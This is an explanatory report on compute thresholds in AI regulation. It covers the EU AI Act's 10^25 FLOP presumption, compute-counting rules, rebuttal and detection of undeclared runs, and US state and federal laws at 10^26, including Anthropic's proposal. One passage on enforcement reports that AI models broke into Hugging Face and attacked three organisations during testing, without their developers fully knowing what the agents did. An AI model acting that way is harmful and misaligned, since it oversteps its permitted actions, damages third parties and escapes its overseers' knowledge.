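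The Commission expects the level of ability that defines "the most advanced models" to rise as AI improves, but the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until somebody changes it. Each year, a model just above the threshold is therefore less likely to be among the most advanced, and the presumption becomes less accurate.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

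As worded, Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, even one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But in its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or carry out the safety duties unless it has designated their model. A developer that builds a very capable model with little compute can therefore wait for the Commission to designate the model before doing either.

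### Notification and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the AI Act's *Recital 112*, providers can know this before training ends because they have to plan the run and allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training, in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep monitoring the total, since later training may push the model over the threshold.

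In the notification, the provider estimates the compute to two significant figures and explains the calculation. The notification comes earlier and is simpler than the one under the DMA, in which a company reports user numbers from the past three years.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues examined when a developer can reasonably know that it will cross the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the available chips, but its compute estimate is very uncertain. By the last two weeks before training, it has usually settled the configuration and committed the resources. They consider this the best point for notification, although the regulator would learn little about the risks of a model that does not exist yet, so they also recommend further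 reports when training ends and when the model is final.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, that provider may ask for a reassessment based on reasons that have arisen since the decision.

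Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model could use the list to check whether its provider has the extra duties. The guidelines do not explain how the Commission will compile it.

### The duties under Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

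- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft, leaks and unauthorised access.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the general duties, unless the model has systemic risk. All providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by showing that their alternative measures are adequate. The four duties apply together, whereas telecoms regulators choose which obligations to impose, but the Commission says that the measures should be proportionate to the risk.

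### Counting with parameters and tokens

A provider can estimate training compute from the model's design. For most large language models, the formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

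Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is almost four times the threshold. The formula ignores some of the extra computation that long texts require, but Erben and colleagues found that a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

A "mixture of experts" model sends each token to only a few of its specialised subnetworks. Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. If all the parameters were active for every token, it would use 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

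### Counting with chips and time

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the average fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It never reaches 100 percent, partly because the chips have to wait for data and for one another.

The Commission's guidelines apply this formula to an unnamed image generator with 1 billion parameters. It trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which the Commission assumes can perform 300 trillion operations per second at 50 percent utilisation:

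200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. Another of its examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours to train on the faster H100 chip, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. The total was about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, a developer would need about 5.6 million H100 hours to reach 10^25. A cluster of 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, would cross the threshold in about two weeks.

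Providers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could therefore be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, and might already be above the threshold.

The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of their numerical precision. Developers can often double a chip's speed by halving the number of bits used for each number, so that training reaches 10^25 operations in half the time. Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, so counting the operations equally seems reasonable.

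### What belongs in the cumulative total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) before or after release.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data the provider discards |
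| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that grades answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

Synthetic data is data that a computer generates, often with another AI model. Suppose a provider trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a parent model with 400 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 9.2 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If the provider generated 20 trillion tokens and kept the better half, the total would be 1.7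 × 10^25. If the text were public, only the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP used for training would count.

The provider does not count the parent's training, which might have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP, in any of these cases. The small model can therefore acquire some of a much larger model's abilities without the larger model's compute counting towards its total. A practical reason for the exclusion is that nobody can reliably calculate how much of the parent's training ended up in the smaller model. But the exclusion makes this technique attractive to a developer that wants to stay below the threshold.

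Erben and colleagues would also have excluded the compute used to generate synthetic data, since developers can reuse the data for other models and outsiders can hardly tell which model generated it. They acknowledged that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They also proposed that a developer combining existing models should count only the compute of the largest one. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, rather than 10^26 under the Commission's rule. The Commission's rule makes it harder to hide compute but probably overstates what the combined model can do.

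### Modified models and new versions

The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so releasing an improved version under a new name does not reset the compute count. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and later training adds 2 × 10^24, the model crosses the threshold and the provider must notify the Commission.

The same rule can also help a provider. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission acknowledges that a version released in 2026 may benefit from that delay if it is based on an older pre-training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a version qualifies, because they would need unpublished details of its training.

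A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit for such a model takes on the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too.

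The Commission concedes that few modifications are that large. The rule could also leave a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, exceeds the threshold, but the first company stayed below it, and the second would not normally count as a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and the Commission can designate models on qualitative grounds.

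### How a provider can rebut the presumption

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most direct way is to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and ability to use tools.

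The Commission considers both how far a model exceeds the threshold and what the model can do. If a model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the largest models used 5 × 10^26, and it scored far below them on standard tests, its provider would have a good argument against the presumption. That argument would be much harder to make if the model's scores were close to those of the leading models.

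A provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal to help with cyberattacks. The Commission considers that such a model still presents systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The mobile operator Kyivstar, by contrast, rebutted a presumption of dominance partly with evidence about its own behaviour. The stricter approach makes sense for AI because the duties exist partly to check that safeguards work, and safeguards might go untested if providers could cite them to avoid those duties.

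A provider that wants to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities must produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The same standard appears in the DMA, so ByteDance's appeal over it could influence how the courts read the AI Act. But an AI provider can produce evidence more easily than ByteDance could, because it can test its own model and compare the results with published scores for other models.

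Because the deadline is early, a provider that notifies before training can offer only forecasts, and it may not know what the most advanced models will be able to do by the time its own is ready. The Commission may therefore consider information that arrives later and attach conditions for reassessment to its decision. Meanwhile the duties continue to apply. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first show the provider a draft and hear its response. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the Commission can reverse the decision if the facts change substantially or the information was misleading.

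The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals since August 2025. Its guidance cites no successful rebuttal, and it is unclear whether any provider has succeeded. By comparison, 12 rebuttals have succeeded under the DMA.

### Detecting an undeclared training run

A provider could try to avoid the duties by underreporting its compute or by not reporting a training run at all. Erben and colleagues discuss how a regulator might detect either.

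The regulator can check a declared figure by asking for estimates by both methods and comparing them. To make both estimates too low, the developer would have to falsify its figures for chips, training time, parameters and data consistently. The regulator could also estimate compute from electricity use. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a run that consumed 8 million kilowatt-hours used about 5.7 million chip-hours. On H100 chips at 50 percent utilisation, that is just over 10^25 FLOP.

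These checks can expose only large discrepancies. The two methods can differ by a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses, even if everybody is honest. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. A regulator would probably not notice if a provider reported 8 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^25, unless it obtained the provider's records.

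An undeclared run is harder to find, because the regulator first has to suspect that it took place. Erben and colleagues suggest four sources of information:

- cloud companies, which could have to identify customers that rent very large amounts of computing power
- a register of large computing clusters and their owners
- the model's performance, from which the regulator can estimate how much compute a typical developer would have needed
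- employees, if the law protects those who report violations.

A register of clusters would let the regulator estimate training compute even if the developer published nothing. The estimates would be rough because the regulator might know, for example, that a developer used a cluster of H100 chips for 60 days but not know the chips' utilisation, which is typically between 20 and 60 percent for language models.

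| Chips | FLOP at 20% utilisation | FLOP at 60% utilisation | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 5,000 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| 16,384 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The table assumes 16-bit precision. With 8-bit numbers the chips run about twice as fast, so even the smallest cluster could narrowly exceed the threshold. The regulator would also have to establish that the chips were training one model, since the same cluster might have been used for experiments or for answering customers' questions.

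A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute may come from a developer that under-reported the compute or found a more efficient way to train. The regulator has reason to investigate in both cases, because an efficient model can have high-impact capabilities without crossing the threshold.

The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider, including the compute, training time and energy consumption that all providers of general-purpose models must normally document. Its power to demand data from cloud companies is less clear. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would often need help from foreign governments. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies, or own the data centre itself.

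### The dispute over raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They thought that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold, in their case to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too. Protecting local developers is a different aim from focusing on the riskiest models, and it could justify raising the threshold even if the newly excluded models were dangerous.

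Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise with the compute used to train them. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about a year and a half of growth. Legislators settled on 10^25 operations in late 2023. If the trend had continued for three years after that, a threshold in the same relative position would be between about 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27.

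If the threshold should instead identify models above a fixed level of danger, it might have to fall. Developers keep achieving the same abilities with less compute, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is probably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. However, society may also become better at coping with a given ability, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as models improve. But Article 55 is about risk, and a model can remain dangerous after a rival builds a better one.

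Raising the threshold would also shift the burden of proof. At present, the provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to explain why the duties should not apply to it. Under a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would have to investigate the model and show that it posed systemic risk. This would suit a regulator with a small staff if most such models were harmless, but providers of the dangerous ones would have no such duties until the Commission had investigated them.

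One alternative is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute, so that it rises without a new decision each time. Erben and colleagues point out that this could make it hard for developers to plan, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. Announcing a record run would raise the threshold and could free smaller competitors from their duties, while keeping the run secret would hold it down. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with reviews twice a year.

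Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold, or add other indicators, without a new law. It can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Changing the DMA's thresholds is harder because only legislators can do it. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital laws. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months.

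The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems such as those used in recruitment. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. There is no public sign of a delegated act since April, so the threshold was probably still 10^25 at the end of 2026.

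### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said the office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The companies replied, and the office was still analysing their answers in early November.

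The AI Office soon faced more urgent questions about security incidents during testing. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control and said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

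The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing. The compute threshold can bring a provider under a reporting duty, but the regulator still depends on the provider to notice incidents.

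The incidents also raise the legal question of when the duties begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Yet the Commission expects to be notified before training and treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. A provider might argue that the exclusion covers an attack by an unreleased model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

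The same people expected formal investigations of both companies to begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

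## The 10^26 line in American and South Korean law

American lawmakers also use training compute to choose which AI developers to regulate, but most have set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that use 10^26 as a definitional threshold, with no right of rebuttal. South Korea uses the same number, but only as one of several conditions.

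### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the threshold. It required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of red-teaming. Because integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) also counted, developers could not avoid the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

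The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also required owners to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 50 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. The government would therefore have known where the largest training runs could take place, making them harder to hide.

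These figures were provisional. The Commerce Department was supposed to set the technical conditions and update them regularly, so officials could have changed the threshold without Congress.

No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, according to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Outside researchers estimate the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold but below the American one, which was meant for GPT-4's successors.

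President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of xAI's Grok 3, the first model known to have crossed the threshold. The order may still have produced some reports about models above the threshold, because developers had to report training that was planned or under way. But it ended too early for anyone to judge how well the threshold would have worked on released models.

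The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado objects that legislators intended to catch only a handful of systems. But the number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company may release many of them. A company that already has a safety framework for its first such model also has less to do for later ones.

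### California's first attempt and the veto

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a second condition, that training cost more than 100 million dollars at market prices for cloud computing.

The two conditions would have covered nearly the same models at first. A developer needs about 56 million H100 hours to perform 10^26 operations at 50 percent utilisation. If an hour costs 2 dollars, the run costs about 112 million dollars and meets both conditions. If the price later falls to 1 dollar, the same run costs 56 million dollars and no longer meets the cost condition. The developer could use about 1.8 × 10^26 operations before reaching the cost threshold. A cost condition therefore raises the effective compute threshold as hardware gets cheaper, without any amendment to the law. This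 helps smaller companies, but it also exempts models that would have been covered a few years earlier, even though they are no less dangerous.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have placed duties on the auditors and on companies that supply computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

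Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he said the central question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

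Newsom worried about both false negatives and false positives. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and ignores how people use the model. His argument about small models applies equally to that law. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing, so a harmless developer covered by mistake faces a much smaller burden.

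### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that develops one is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

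New York and Illinois have adopted the same two figures.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above 500 million dollars | The same | The same |
| Notable difference | 15 days to report most serious incidents | 72 hours to report them | Independent audits |
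| Changing the definition | New legislation, after yearly advice from a state department | New legislation | New legislation |

In California, every frontier developer has to publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make false statements about catastrophic risks or punish employees who report them.

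A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state its assessments of the risks from using models internally. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

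A developer has duties only if it crosses the compute threshold, and how much it must do then depends on its revenue. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and earns 100 million dollars that year. It is a frontier developer and has the lighter duties. If it earns 600 million dollars in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, even if it has not changed the model.

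New York's RAISE Act originally had a different definition. It required a training cost above 100 million dollars, much as SB 1047 had, and also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

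Removing the cost condition broadened the law to include cheaper training runs above 10^26 operations. But the definition also dropped distilled models, so a model distilled with, say, 10^24 operations is no longer covered. The original model's developer would still be covered, though another company that distilled the model might not be.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as the bill's main distinguishing feature. An audit costs more than a disclosure, so a mistaken classification would cost a company more in Illinois. The revenue threshold offers some protection, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can usually afford an auditor.

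*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report on the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to let developers write their own safety frameworks, but it does not support the threshold, which is itself a detailed rule and will go out of date in the same way.

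### Counting compute under SB 53

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations therefore does not become a frontier developer.

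The EU applies a relative test to modified models, which can give a different answer from California's absolute test. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and adds 6 × 10^25 of its own. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it normally becomes a provider, because it has added more than a third of the original compute. In California it does not become a frontier developer, because its own compute is below 10^26. The absolute test is simpler for the company, which needs to know only its own compute. But several companies could modify a model in turn, and none would become responsible for the result under the absolute test unless its own compute exceeded 10^26.

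SB 53 also leaves open questions about how to count training compute that the EU has answered in detail, such as whether to include the computation used to generate synthetic data. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report presents the law as a way to generate evidence. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

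California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. The statute tells it to prefer definitions under which:

- a developer can work out early, ideally before training, whether the law applies to it
- the calculation is simple
- somebody other than the developer can verify the result.

Compute and revenue do well on the first two criteria, since a developer can plan its training and knows its income. Revenue is also fairly easy to verify, at least for listed companies, but outsiders can often estimate compute only roughly. A test based on what a model can do would probably fail the first criterion, because developers can't be certain of a model's abilities before they train it. The department may therefore find it easier to recommend a new number than a new kind of test. Only the legislature can make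 either change.

### No rebuttal and no designation below the line

Under the American state laws, a developer that trains a poor model with 2 × 10^26 operations can dispute the operation count or its revenue figure. Unlike a provider in the EU, it gains nothing by proving that the model is years behind its competitors.

The lack of a rebuttal is probably reasonable for a small frontier developer, which has to publish a short document and report serious incidents. Those duties may cost less than a rebuttal would. The case for rebuttal is stronger for a large frontier developer, which has to maintain a full safety framework and, in Illinois, undergo audits. But these duties are unlikely to ruin a company that has paid for more than 10^26 operations and earns more than 500 million dollars a year.

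The state laws also have no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and finds in its own tests that the model can help people build biological weapons. The EU would presume that the model has systemic risk, and the Commission could designate it even if training had taken only 8 × 10^24 operations. California's frontier duties would not apply in either case, and the state would have to rely on its ordinary law or amend the statute.

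The higher American threshold therefore produces fewer false positives, but false negatives are harder to correct without qualitative designation. The arrangement also limits officials' discretion, since a state agency cannot designate a company because of its political views or because a competitor has complained.

### Federal bills at 10^26

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used the 10^26 threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. Developers would have to submit models above the threshold to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. They would also have to provide code, training data and model weights on request, and would face daily fines for deploying a model without complying.

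These duties are much more intrusive than California's, but the threshold is no easier to escape. It would also be unusually hard to change. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. Such a resolution normally also needs the president's signature, so updating the number would be almost as hard as passing a new law.

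In June 2026, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft used California's definition and expanded Illinois's requirement for independent audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The two representatives introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

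If a federal law replaces the state laws, its threshold becomes the only one, and a state can no longer compensate for a badly chosen number. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance (Bullock 2026, in *Congress Should Do Something*).

President Trump took a different approach in an executive order he signed the week the draft appeared. The order leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to define which models are covered. An agency with access to classified tests could base the definition on what models can do and change it quickly. But a developer might not be able to tell in advance whether its model would be covered.

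### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 dispute

Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold combined with a test of company size. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than 500 million dollars a year from AI, or spends more than 1 billion dollars a year on AI research and development.

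Anthropic had signalled some dissatisfaction with the 10^26 line earlier, when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and listed the bill's use of compute to select systems among the areas for further work.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and hire independent evaluators. It would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

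David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticised the threshold the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He repeated the criticism on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

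He is right that a training run of 10^25 operations is no longer at the frontier. At 2 dollars per H100 hour, such a run costs about 11 million dollars, which many start-ups can afford. If compute were the bill's only condition, the bill could burden many of them.

But the June framework has a second condition, and a start-up would have to be very large to meet it. The table below applies the framework, the EU rules and the Californian rules to three hypothetical developers.

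| Developer | Largest training run | AI revenue and research spending per year | EU | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | 50 million and 200 million dollars | Presumed systemic risk | No frontier duties | Not covered |
| Established software company | 3 × 10^25 | 800 million and 600 million dollars | Presumed systemic risk | No frontier duties | Covered |
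| Research laboratory with few customers | 2 × 10^26 | 20 million and 1.5 billion dollars | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties only | Covered |

Under the framework, the start-up has no duties even though its model used three times the threshold amount of compute. Sacks's objection fits the software company better, since its model may be well behind the frontier and it would have no duties under the present state laws. His word "eventually" also matters, because the framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. With that growth, more companies will probably pass 500 million dollars in AI revenue, and 10^25 operations will become cheaper for all of them.

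For now, few companies seem to be affected. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web expected the framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. These companies already train models above 10^26, so lowering the line to 10^25 would mainly bring in more of their older or smaller models, along with a few large companies behind the leaders.

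This defence depends on the bill keeping the framework's size condition. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes that condition when discussing the framework and says the bill "materializes" the framework's ideas. Sacks may have been objecting to a definition of frontier models without considering the separate definition of a covered developer, or he may have thought the size condition too weak to help growing companies.

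Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Sacks invests in technology companies that might have to comply with new requirements. Anthropic already does much of what it proposes, so they could cost its competitors more.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics of the bill a few days after the leak. His statement, reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, covers preemption, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and the lessons of the summer's security incidents. He promised to revise the preemption language but did not address the compute threshold.

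Most of the other criticism came from people who thought the bill too weak. Bullock, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He said Anthropic's bill gave officials almost no power to make detailed rules, while FRONTIER gave them strong powers to do so. He thought even someone who takes safety seriously could have a reason to leave those powers out, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

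If no agency has rulemaking power, a numerical threshold could stay in law for years after it has stopped identifying the right developers. The June framework recommended that a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and suggested that a test of capabilities might become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked bill would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Hashim writes that only Congress could then make the rules stronger.

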